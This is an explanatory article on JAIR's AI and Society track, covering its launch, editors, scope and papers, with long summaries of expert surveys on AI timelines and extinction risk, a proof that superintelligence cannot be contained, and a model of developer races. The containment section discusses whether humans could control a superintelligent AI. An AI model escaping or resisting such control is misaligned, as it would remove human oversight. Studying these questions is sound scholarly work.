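# The AI and Society Track of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research

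## What is the track, when did it begin and who has edited it?

The Special Track on AI and Society is part of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), a free, peer-reviewed journal whose papers mostly concern the technical side of AI, such as how to build systems that learn, plan and reason, and how to prove things about them. The track publishes work on how AI affects society, including papers on jobs, consumer law, privacy, the regulation of AI development, and whether people could keep control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Some papers present AI systems meant for a public benefit, such as describing photographs to blind people. The track was open for submissions by September 2017 and still is.

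### The journal

Steven Minton, an AI researcher, conceived JAIR in 1992 and launched it with a great deal of help from eight colleagues. By JAIR's own account, it took its first submissions on 15 June 1993 and published its first article that August, a paper by Michael Wellman on using simulated markets to allocate resources across a network. The web was new, and JAIR can fairly claim to be one of the first scientific journals on it. Ken Forbus, one of the eight, says in Northwestern Engineering's *Elkind Reflects on Her Role as JAIR Editor-in-Chief* that the journal treated the electronic version of a paper as the official one, which was also unusual at the time. JAIR had a printed edition too, because Mike Morgan of the publisher Morgan Kaufmann agreed to sell one even though anyone could download the papers for free.

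JAIR is still free for both readers and authors. This is called diamond open access, as distinct from open access in which the author or the author's university pays a fee for each accepted paper. For most of its life, JAIR managed this by spending hardly any money. It describes a "budgetless" enterprise that ran on donated labour, with computers and office support from universities, companies and a NASA research centre. Its publisher, the AI Access Foundation, is a US charity. Donated labour is apparently no longer enough, since Minton asks for $500,000 in the foundation's fundraising appeal, *JAIR Sustainability Campaign*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for the field, has given $150,000 of it.

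JAIR says it covers all areas of AI and lists agents, automated reasoning, search, knowledge representation, machine learning, language, planning, robotics, vision and uncertainty. The list does not include ethics, law or the economy. Two papers in the volume that JAIR (2026) dates to September 2026 illustrate the journal's usual subjects. One is about neural networks that come with a formal certificate of how they behave, and the other is about how likely a large electorate is to have a candidate who would beat every rival head to head.

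Edith Elkind, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has been one of JAIR's three editors-in-chief since 2025 and handles five to seven new submissions a week. Most are technical, and Elkind said readers might not expect the section on societal impact. "Those are not technical, but they are still scientific papers," Elkind told Northwestern Engineering, explaining that the authors support their reasoning with data and do not just imagine what may happen. However, JAIR also lists some technical papers in the track because of what their techniques are for, including a method for detecting rumours with adversarial training and an algorithm for choosing whom to reach first so that a message spreads fairly through a large social network.

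### What a special track is

JAIR publishes papers on one theme in a special track, whereas journals usually put them in a special issue with guest editors and a single publication date. According to JAIR's *FAQ*, authors submit papers to a track over a period of time, and each paper comes out in a regular issue without being held for the others. The journal then gathers the papers into a "virtual collection", a web page with links to them and an introduction by the track's editors. JAIR's *Special Tracks* menu has more than a dozen entries, ranging from COVID-19 to routing many robots at once without collisions. Two of them cover the results of planning competitions.

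The current policy lets any group of editors propose a track if at least one is a current or former JAIR associate editor, one of the people who handle submissions day to day. The advisory board and the associate editors can comment on the proposal, and the editors-in-chief decide within a month. The track's own editors then advertise for papers, choose reviewers and decide which papers to accept. They may submit papers themselves, but JAIR assigns those to an associate editor from outside the track. The choice of track editors therefore matters quite a lot, because they decide what counts as a good paper on the theme.

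AI and Society fits the policy only loosely. Under the policy, the editors announce a submission window and write a preface once most of the papers are out. The track's page has no closing date and no preface. It still shows the original launch announcement, above a note that the contents will appear as papers are accepted. In practice the track is a standing section, much like the tracks for survey articles and for award-winning conference papers.

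### What it was for

In the launch announcement, JAIR gives the track two goals. One is to provide "scholarly input" to the public debate about the impact of AI. JAIR's reason is that AI is rarely out of the news and people want to understand what it will do in the short and long term. The other goal is to be a forum for AI research "focused on social good". JAIR says the track is open to all aspects of AI's impact on society, including "ethics, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history, and politics".

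These are different kinds of work. A lawyer or an economist could do the first without writing code, and would naturally produce an argument or a survey. The second is still AI research, with an algorithm and an experiment, though the novelty may lie in the application. Because JAIR put both in one track instead of running two, the same few editors would have to judge both legal analyses and image-captioning systems. The first list of editors looks like an attempt to cover that range.

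### Dating the launch

The launch announcement is undated. The earliest firm evidence of the track is a blog post of 20 September 2017 by the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The post, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), invites papers for the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). It also mentions "the JAIR special track on AI and Society" and links to the track's call for papers on JAIR's website, so the track existed by then, at least as a call for papers.

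Searches found no earlier dated announcement, so any earlier start date is a guess, though there are some hints that the track did not begin much earlier. Meetings on the subject were recent. AAAI's annual conference had hosted workshops on AI, ethics and society in 2015, 2016 and 2017. On the 2017 workshop's page, hosted by the University of New South Wales in Sydney, the organisers wrote of "an increasing appetite" for places to hold such discussions. The JAIR announcement contains a similar phrase, "a strong appetite within society". Two of the workshop's speakers, Milind Tambe and Toby Walsh, went on to edit the track, and another, Stuart Russell, became an associate editor. The best guess seems to be that the track launched in 2017, though 2016 is also possible.

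The track and the AIES conference were linked from the start. AAAI and ACM jointly held the first AIES in New Orleans on 2 and 3 February 2018, alongside AAAI's main conference. Papers of up to six pages plus references were due by 31 October 2017. Some accepted papers would then "have the opportunity to be considered" for the JAIR track, and the same offer appears in the conference's own call, AAAI and ACM's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. JAIR peer-reviews everything in the track, so a paper from the conference still had to pass the journal's review.

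Computer scientists treat a conference paper as a proper publication, but in philosophy, economics and law it is the journal article that counts, and some journals refuse results that have already appeared in a conference volume. The organisers of AIES therefore let authors print a one-page abstract in the proceedings and save the full paper for a journal. The JAIR track gave such authors one obvious place to send it.

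A small textual clue also suggests that the two projects shared some authors, or at least a draft. The call that ACM SIGAI posted lists AI and computer science, followed by the same eight disciplines as in JAIR's announcement, in the same order, from ethics to politics. This overlap does not show which text came first.

### The editors

Besides its main editors, the track once had six associate editors, each covering one subject. JAIR now lists all six as former editors, without dates.

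| Subject | Associate editor | Who this is |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Economics | Erik Brynjolfsson | Economist who studies what digital technology does to productivity and jobs |
| AI and Psychology | Gary Marcus | Cognitive psychologist and well-known critic of deep learning |
| Long Term Societal Impact of AI | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook |
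| AI and Autonomy | Manuela Veloso | Roboticist, for many years at Carnegie Mellon University |
| AI and Philosophy | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, author of *Superintelligence* and founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| AI and Law | Rebecca Crootof | Legal scholar who has written on autonomous weapons |

The plan seems to have been that a paper on liability, for example, would go to an editor who knew the law. Four of the six editors came from outside computer science, which is very unusual for a journal like JAIR. Crootof's biography at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (*Dr. Rebecca Crootof*), lists the JAIR post alongside clerkships for two federal judges and a place on the think tank's task force on AI and national security. AIES had a similar design. Its first call named one programme chair each for AI, the workforce and philosophy, with a fourth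 for law still to be found.

The editors covered the track's subjects unevenly. Sociology, history and politics had no editor, although the announcement had promised them, and neither did fairness and bias, which later supplied a good share of the track's papers. The distant future was very well covered. Russell had it as an official subject, and Bostrom, nominally there for philosophy, was best known for arguing that machines smarter than people could threaten human survival. A mainstream technical journal thus gave that worry two of six seats, which suggests it was not a fringe concern in 2017.

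The track editors ranked above the associate editors, and JAIR names two former ones. One of them, Milind Tambe, works on AI for public purposes such as health and wildlife protection. Tambe gave the invited talk at the 2017 workshop. Its topic, how to use AI for social good, is almost word for word the track's second goal. Tambe (2024) lists a chair at Harvard and the post of director of AI for Social Good at Google Research.

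The other is Vincent Conitzer, whose research applies game theory and economics to AI and who has held concurrent professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University. Conitzer's CV from about 2022 lists the job as starting in 2019 and still ongoing, so Conitzer cannot have run the track when it opened, unless unofficially. The CV also shows close ties between the track and the AIES conference. Conitzer joined the conference's steering committee in 2017 and was its programme co-chair in 2019, the same year the JAIR post began. Tambe's dates are harder to establish, and so is who ran the track in 2017.

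The track's page names four current editors:

- Ulises Cortés, an AI professor in Barcelona
- Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden
- Marija Slavkovik, who works on machine ethics at the University of Bergen in Norway
- Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW

All four are AI researchers with a strong interest in ethics or policy. The economist, psychologist, philosopher and lawyer are no longer editors, and JAIR lists no replacements. An editor can still ask a lawyer to review a paper on law, but a computer scientist now picks the lawyer and weighs the review. Walsh has the longest history with the journal, having been its editor-in-chief in 2007 and 2008. JAIR's *Volume 64 Masthead*, from 2019, lists Walsh under "Special Projects", which may have included the track.

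JAIR's pages are inconsistent about who edits the track now. In May 2026, the *Editorial Team* page listed only Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University who studies systems of interacting agents, under "AI and Society Track Editors". It listed Cortés, Slavkovik and Walsh as ordinary associate editors and did not include Dignum. The track's page does not mention Singh. JAIR's *Volume 83 Masthead*, from 2025, lists Dignum as an associate editor and Singh on the editorial board, and has no heading for the track. Singh most likely took on the track in late 2025 or early 2026 and nobody updated the track's page. But the heading on the team page is plural, so Singh may have joined the other four rather than replaced them.

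## What does the track accept, and how does that differ from the rest of the journal?

The call on JAIR's page for the track invites four types of article:

- regular journal articles, which present novel research
- viewpoints, which are opinion pieces of up to 2,000 words
- point/counterpoints, in which two viewpoints take opposite sides of an argument
- multi-author discussions, in which perhaps half a dozen people argue over one issue

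JAIR expected to commission many of the point/counterpoints and discussions, presumably because someone has to find a person to argue the other side of a debate. Everything in the track goes through peer review, so commissioned pieces can still be rejected.

Viewpoints and point/counterpoints can be written without collecting any data, but JAIR's call does require "facts or principled arguments". It also allows figures about the field itself, such as funding trends or the demographics of researchers. Someone who thinks companies have too much influence over AI research could support this with a tally of who pays for it, or with a careful argument about conflicts of interest, but could not just assert it. JAIR describes the best pieces as "provocative" and says it will not avoid controversial issues, though it wants authors to deal with them fairly.

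This leaves reviewers a lot of discretion, because a philosopher and an economist may disagree about what counts as a principled argument. Some papers are easier to judge. Northwestern Engineering reports that JAIR has recently received submissions consisting largely of transcripts of conversations with language models, offered as evidence of machine consciousness. The track has published a very different paper on AI consciousness, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025), which proposes five principles for research organisations and argues that even those not studying consciousness need a policy, since they might create a conscious system by accident.

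### What counts as new

The call defines novelty unusually broadly for regular articles. An article can present a new AI technique, as in any technical journal. It can also apply an existing technique to a new domain where it benefits society, and the technique then need not advance the state of the art "if the application itself is particularly novel". A careful experimental comparison of several techniques in such an application can also count as novel.

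Suppose a researcher uses a routing algorithm from an old textbook to help a charity deliver donated food to shelters before it spoils. The track could accept the paper if nobody had used the algorithm for this purpose before and the charity threw away less food as a result. A reviewer for a technical journal could reasonably object that the paper adds nothing to what we know about routing. If somebody had already used the algorithm this way, the researcher could instead compare five known algorithms on the same deliveries.

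All of these examples of novelty involve AI techniques. A lawyer's analysis or a survey of public opinion does not obviously fit any of them, although the same page invites work on law and sociology. JAIR fixed this in its later calls for tracks on fairness and on human-AI collaboration by adding new analyses, theories and models to the list. The editors of AI and Society seem to interpret their rule broadly, since they have accepted a comparison of national AI strategies in the Gulf states and an analysis of the burden of proof in liability cases.

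### The charter of the main journal

JAIR's editorial charter sets stricter standards for the journal as a whole, mainly for evidence. Authors must support all their claims "by empirical experiments or theoretical analyses", and any experiments should be reproducible. Papers should have both practical and theoretical significance, and should explain what the authors learned as well as what they did. The charter doesn't list ethics or policy among the journal's subjects, but the list is only illustrative.

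The food-delivery paper might not meet the requirement for theoretical significance. A viewpoint would have difficulty meeting the rule on claims, because an argument for a policy is not an experiment, and most computer scientists would probably take "theoretical analyses" to mean something closer to a proof. A philosopher could read the phrase more broadly.

A 2,000-word argument about AI and jobs would not be too short for JAIR, since short articles are welcome under the charter and the journal publishes very brief research notes. But it doesn't suit either the research note or the other category, the survey article. A research note has to extend or evaluate earlier work, usually on a narrow technical problem, and a survey has to analyse a body of existing research. JAIR also announced that it would pause survey submissions from 1 December 2026 to set new criteria, and planned to reopen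 them in January 2027.

### The policy on special tracks

The AI and Society track has no deadline, whereas JAIR's general policy on special tracks is written for projects that end. That policy provides for a submission window and a closing preface, and it requires the people who propose a track to supply a timetable along with their reasons and the intended content.

The track on AI and COVID-19 is an example of the usual process. *Introduction to the Special Track on Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19* (Michalowski, Moskovitch and Chawla, 2023) summarises the papers in three pages and reports that four of 24 submissions were accepted. The AI and Society track gives no such figure, so outsiders cannot tell how selective it is.

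The policy also allows at most two rounds of review. If a paper needs a major revision, the editors do not accept it in the first round, but they can encourage resubmission within a few months. Elsewhere in JAIR, major revisions usually have no time limit. A tight limit helps editors finish a collection, but there is much less reason for one in a track that never closes. It is unclear whether AI and Society enforces the limit.

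The policy's conflict-of-interest rule, which sends track editors' own papers to an outside associate editor, works equally well for an open-ended track. The rule may rarely have been needed, since no current or former track editor is an author of any paper on the track's contents page.

### Other tracks that take work on society

JAIR may also have accepted papers about society outside this track. From December 2023 to July 2024, JAIR's *Fairness and Bias in AI* was open to regular articles and 2,000-word viewpoints. Its scope included legal and social perspectives as well as technical subjects such as fairness metrics and methods for auditing AI systems. One of its four editors is Virginia Dignum, whom JAIR also lists as an editor of AI and Society.

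A second track covered AI systems that work with people and add to human intelligence instead of replacing it. According to JAIR's *Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence*, it took viewpoints and multi-author discussions as well as regular articles, and its topics included human control over AI systems and the role of law and politics in their design. JAIR (2023) circulated the call that January with a deadline of 15 May, and the track has since closed. The fairness track also planned to publish longer versions of selected papers from a recent workshop in Kraków, and the hybrid intelligence track planned to do the same for a recent conference in Amsterdam.

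The COVID-19 track was more technical. One of its four papers uses a simulated population to find policies that limit economic damage without overwhelming hospitals, and another compares ways to extract symptoms from emergency department notes. Both papers would have fitted AI and Society's goal of presenting AI research for social good.

The boundaries between these tracks are therefore loose. AI and Society has itself published several papers on fairness, and in the spring of 2024 someone with a new fairness paper could apparently have submitted it to either of two special tracks or to the main journal.

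### What the track has published

In May 2026, the track's contents page listed 22 papers. Three had "Viewpoint" in the title, and none was labeled a point/counterpoint or a discussion. So the track has apparently published neither of the two types that JAIR expected to commission. The most likely reason is that an editor with another full-time job would have to recruit several authors and get them to respond to one another.

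The list is incomplete. At least four more papers carry the track's label:

- Zanzotto (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence*, a viewpoint on paying people whose work AI systems learn from
- Vanhée and Borit (2022), in *Ethical By Designer*, a viewpoint on training AI designers to behave ethically
- Butlin and Lappas's paper on consciousness research
- Sarkar and Hadfield, in *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, a paper of March 2026 on why public opinion looks more extreme online than it is

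That makes at least 26 papers, five of them viewpoints. The omissions span seven years, so a delay in adding the newest papers does not fully explain them. Sarkar and Hadfield's paper also lists Toby Walsh as its handling editor, so Walsh was probably still working on the track until shortly before the paper appeared.

The table sorts the 26 papers by main subject, though some could go in more than one row. For example, a paper on fair and private voting rules counts under fairness.

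| Main subject | On the contents page | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 6 | 0 |
| Law, regulation and governance | 5 | 0 |
| Advanced AI, its abilities and its risks | 5 | 1 |
| Applications with a public benefit | 2 | 0 |
| Work and pay | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching ethics | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 |
| Cities and public debate | 1 | 1 |

The launch announcement promised history as a topic, but no paper in the track is devoted to it. The contents page gives no years, but the track published one paper a year from 2017 to 2019 and two in 2020, and has averaged between three and four a year since. The track is a small part of the journal. ML Anthology's *JAIR 2025* lists 130 papers for that year, and only three of them are among the track's 26.

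At least two of the viewpoints are almost certainly well over the 2,000-word limit, even without their references. Zanzotto's takes up 10 pages and Vanhée and Borit's takes up 13. A full page in the format JAIR used then holds roughly 500 words, so 2,000 words should fill about four. Both pieces also took a long time to appear for short opinion pieces meant to inform a public debate. Zanzotto submitted in February 2018 and JAIR published the piece a year later, while Vanhée and Borit waited eight months. JAIR says it reviews papers within about three months, but authors then need time to revise.

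JAIR's volumes list track papers under "Articles" with everything else, so it is hard to tell what else belongs to the track. *Vol. 84 (2025)* includes a viewpoint on explainable AI that is missing from the track's page. It also includes *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI experts. Katja Grace and John Salvatier had earlier co-written another such survey, which is one of the track's three listed viewpoints. The track's page may have omitted the newer survey too, or JAIR may have published it as an ordinary article.

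### Should the track be separate?

The best reason for a separate track is probably that it can find suitable reviewers. An associate editor who works on planning algorithms may not know who should review a paper on consumer law. The AIES conference deals with this by choosing chairs from several fields, which AAAI lists as computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. JAIR's track once had associate editors with a similar range of expertise, but all its listed editors are now AI researchers, so this reason is weaker than it was.

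A track can also accept some good arguments that a journal would have to reject if it held every paper to the standard of an experiment or a theorem. Elkind defends the track's papers on the grounds that their authors support their reasoning with data. That defence suits the surveys and the labour-market research, but it doesn't do justice to the viewpoints, which need no new data.

Nobody seems to have argued publicly against the track, but one could object to it on two grounds. If papers on the effects of AI have their own track, researchers who build AI systems may conclude that those effects are somebody else's subject. And if the track accepts papers whose methods are not new, a hiring committee might give less weight to a publication there, even though it was peer reviewed.

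The first worry seems overstated, because JAIR does little to keep the work apart. Track papers appear in the same volumes as the rest. ML Anthology's list for 2025 also includes about ten papers on subjects such as discrimination, machine ethics and deception by language models. These papers are not on the track's page, although some may belong to the fairness track or the hybrid one. The second worry is harder to dismiss, and nothing JAIR publishes would settle it.

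On balance, a separate track makes most sense for opinion pieces and for work on law or policy, which have no obvious place under the charter, and less sense for a new method of detecting rumours, which an ordinary associate editor could have handled. Sarkar and Hadfield's paper is in between. Its argument rests on a game-theoretic model and simulations, which many JAIR reviewers could check, but a political scientist would be a better judge of whether people on social media behave as the model assumes.

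## What has the track published on advanced AI and its risks?

Between 2018 and 2021 the track published four papers on how capable AI might become and what could go wrong. Two report surveys of AI researchers, one proves that no program can check every other program for danger, and one models a race between AI developers. JAIR also lists *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, which discusses systems that learn by trial and error.

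### When researchers expect machines to overtake people

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is based on a survey emailed to all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, and 352 people (21%) replied. JAIR published the paper in 2018 as a viewpoint, although it reports a large survey and is 26 pages long. Three of the five authors worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the authors thank him for inspiring the work. Bostrom was also one of the track's associate editors, though that doesn't mean he handled the paper.

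The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is very demanding, since it covers plumbing and surgery as well as office work. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Respondents disagreed a lot, and the 50% date was 30 years away for those with a first degree from Asia and 74 years away for those with one from North America.

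The wording of the question mattered even more. The researchers asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for machines that beat people at every task. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The forecasts were also later when respondents were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

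Respondents also had to assume that such machines would exist and predict the long-run outcome. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. A 5% chance of something like extinction would be enormous for any other technology, but 5% is also the sort of round number people give when they have no real idea.

More prominent researchers were less likely to reply to the survey. Respondents had about 2,700 citations on average, compared with 4,500 for a sample of those who did not respond. This probably had little effect on the forecasts, because citation counts did not predict when respondents expected advanced AI to arrive.

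Grace and several new co-authors repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. JAIR published the results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but not in this track. On its first page, the paper is listed under the Surveys track, which is for reviews of existing research, so perhaps someone took "survey" to mean a literature review. The associate editor was Virginia Dignum, whom JAIR also lists as an editor of AI and Society.

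In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had published at any of six venues, a response rate of 15%. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved by 13 years in the year ChatGPT launched. Answers still depended on how the question was worded. The 50% date for automating all jobs was 2116, and people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice as far as people asked to give years for fixed probabilities.

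The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, and the medians for three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues also cite lower estimates from a study by Karger and others, in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Karger's team also found that college graduates' estimates of such risks differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The surveys are therefore good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

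The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2024 and a good high-school history essay by 2026, and language models did both a few years early. Their forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate contest, in about 2050, and to prove theorems fit for top journals in about 2059. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues still expected publishable theorems to take 22 years and a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27. But Grace and colleagues note that by July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That result makes the 2050 forecast for the Putnam look far too late. The theorem forecast is harder to judge because the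 2016 milestone also required the AI to think of the theorems and to work routinely and without help.

Robots, by contrast, have progressed more slowly than forecast. The 2016 forecast was that they would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still expected this in the following decade. Robots also cannot yet wire a new house, which the 2023 respondents expected in about 2040, and high-level machine intelligence has not been achieved.

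The forecasts for essays, code and contest mathematics all seem to have been too late, although an early arrival does not by itself refute a forecast that gave a 50% chance by a later date, since the forecast also gave some chance to earlier dates. The dates for high-level machine intelligence come from the same people and the same method, which is a reason not to rely on them heavily. If anything, they look too late for intellectual work, but physical work could still delay a milestone that requires machines to do every task.

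### Whom researchers trust, and what they refuse to build

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2016 survey, also worked on the track's second one, which covered politics instead of dates. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, most of whom had papers at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The team compared their answers with those from a 2018 poll of 2,000 US adults.

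Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. The biggest disagreements with the American public were over the United Nations, which researchers gave 1.74 and the public 1.06, and the US military, which researchers working in the US gave 0.73 and the public 1.56. Researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the other companies, and Facebook least among the American ones. These ratings date from three years before ChatGPT and could be quite different now.

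Opposition to military work varied by application. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Respondents risked nothing by saying this in a survey, and academics responded at a higher rate than people in industry, who are more likely to face the choice. Still, in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Among the survey's respondents, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

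Researchers were also willing to accept some restraint in their own work. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing before they publish. When asked what authors must always share, 84% said a general description of the methods, but only 22% said the trained model.

In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it had, up from 47% in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that this rise may come from a change of definition. In 2016, safety research meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what AI can do. In 2019, it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few people would oppose. The later surveys by Grace and colleagues returned to the 2016 definition and got 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, which is strong evidence that opinion had shifted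 by 2022.

### Can a program tell whether any other program is dangerous?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of a machine far more intelligent than people. They relied on Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can work out in a finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Watching a program run does not always settle the question, because one that is still running may stop later.

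The proof shows that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose somebody has written Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly answers whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Pick any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that certainly does harm people.
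4. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine. If T runs for ever, it never gets there. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T halts.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker, without running it. The checker's answer reveals whether T halts.

This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist. The proof is correct but not very new. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no such checker can exist for any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves cite Rice's theorem to argue that we might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

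To get from the theorem to the claim in the title, the authors also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. If so, a question about this one machine includes the question about every program, because any program could appear in its input.

The press coverage mostly skipped this step, and so did the headline from the authors' own side, the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which takes the dangers of AI seriously, published a rebuttal. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a method for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints one harmless line and stops is predictable.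 Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also formally verified software as large as an operating system, which means they proved mathematically that it does what it should. The extra assumption need not hold either, since developers could in principle build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

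Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable, and that verification works for restricted kinds of program, but they don't think a restricted program could help with problems like epidemics or climate change. This is the main disagreement, and the theorem does not resolve it, because whether someone can build a very capable system in a form that allows proofs is an engineering question. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

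The authors also conclude that even in the best case a checker would have a small but positive error rate. These errors need not be dangerous, however. A cautious checker could approve a program only if it finds a proof of harmlessness within a day, and reject everything else. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, provided the proofs rest on a correct description of the world. Iyad Rahwan, one of the authors, told the Max Planck Society that nobody would know whether a containment algorithm had stopped or was still analysing the threat, but a time limit solves that problem too.

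Later mathematics has made the paper's own example out of date. A busy beaver is the program that does the most before it halts, among all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs of size five were still unresolved. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts and checked the whole proof by computer. The longest-running program that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. So people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, as CSER said. But these programs were tiny, the previous such value had been found more than 40 years earlier, and the difficulty grows without limit as programs get bigger.

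### A race between careful and careless developers

In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when it makes sense to force AI developers who are racing one another to be careful. They had no data on such a race, so they built a model. They add that the race need not be real at first, because believing in it may be enough to make developers cut corners.

Two developers compete for a prize, B, which goes to whoever first completes W rounds of work. Each round, they also earn a smaller income, b, from their products. A safe developer pays c for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at speed s > 1, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also be found out in any round and lose that round's income. A third type, the conditional player, starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

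Take a short race with the paper's own numbers: a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and an unsafe speed of 1.5. The product income of 4 and the safety cost of 1 are tiny by comparison, so they can be left out. Two safe developers share the prize and get 5,000 each over 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, which makes 75 per round before allowing for setbacks. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, or 150 per round, and the rival gets nothing. Multiplying the unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding a setback gives this table:

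| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 |

At 60%, each developer does better by being unsafe, whether the other is safe (60 rather than 50) or unsafe (30 rather than 0), yet both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. In this prisoner's dilemma, regulation that makes both safe leaves both better off. At 20%, the same regulation does harm because it cuts their payoffs from 60 to 50. At 90%, regulation is unnecessary because neither developer gains by abandoning safety while the other is safe.

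Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. To see what developers would do, Han and colleagues simulate 100 of them who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Safety then spreads if safe developers do better than unsafe ones against an even mix of the two, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Regulation helps when p is between those two values. This range is wider with more than two teams, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners.

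In a long race, by contrast, product income matters more than the distant prize. Suppose there are a million rounds, a 40% chance of a setback and no monitoring. Developers earn 1 per round if they are all safe and 1.2 if they are all unsafe. But conditional players hinder the spread of unsafe behaviour, because an unsafe developer gains on them only in the first round. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This conclusion deserves little weight because, in the preprint's payoff table, conditional players who copy an unsafe rival save the cost of precautions but never suffer a setback. If they ran the same risk as other unsafe developers, unsafe behaviour would spread in this example without any encouragement from policymakers.

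The short race also has a questionable feature, which is that the safe developer gets nothing even when the unsafe leader suffers a setback. In reality, the safe developer might then win. If it did, it would average 60 per round against an unsafe rival in the 60% row, and being unsafe would no longer be the better choice against every opponent.

The paper acknowledges some simplifications. In its model, accidents do not slow the race or damage public trust, and there is only one finishing line, whereas general AI would probably need many separate advances. The most important simplification for policy is that the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. The paper extends the model to setbacks that hit all the competitors, which leaves the boundaries for the short race unchanged, but the payoffs still exclude harm to the public. Including that harm would make unsafe development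 look worse and widen the range in which regulation helps. The model is therefore a reasonable argument that rules can backfire when the risks are small and fall on the developers themselves, but it is a poor guide to the extinction-level risks in the surveys, because most of the people who would lose are not in the race.

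## What has the track published on work, law, fairness and privacy?

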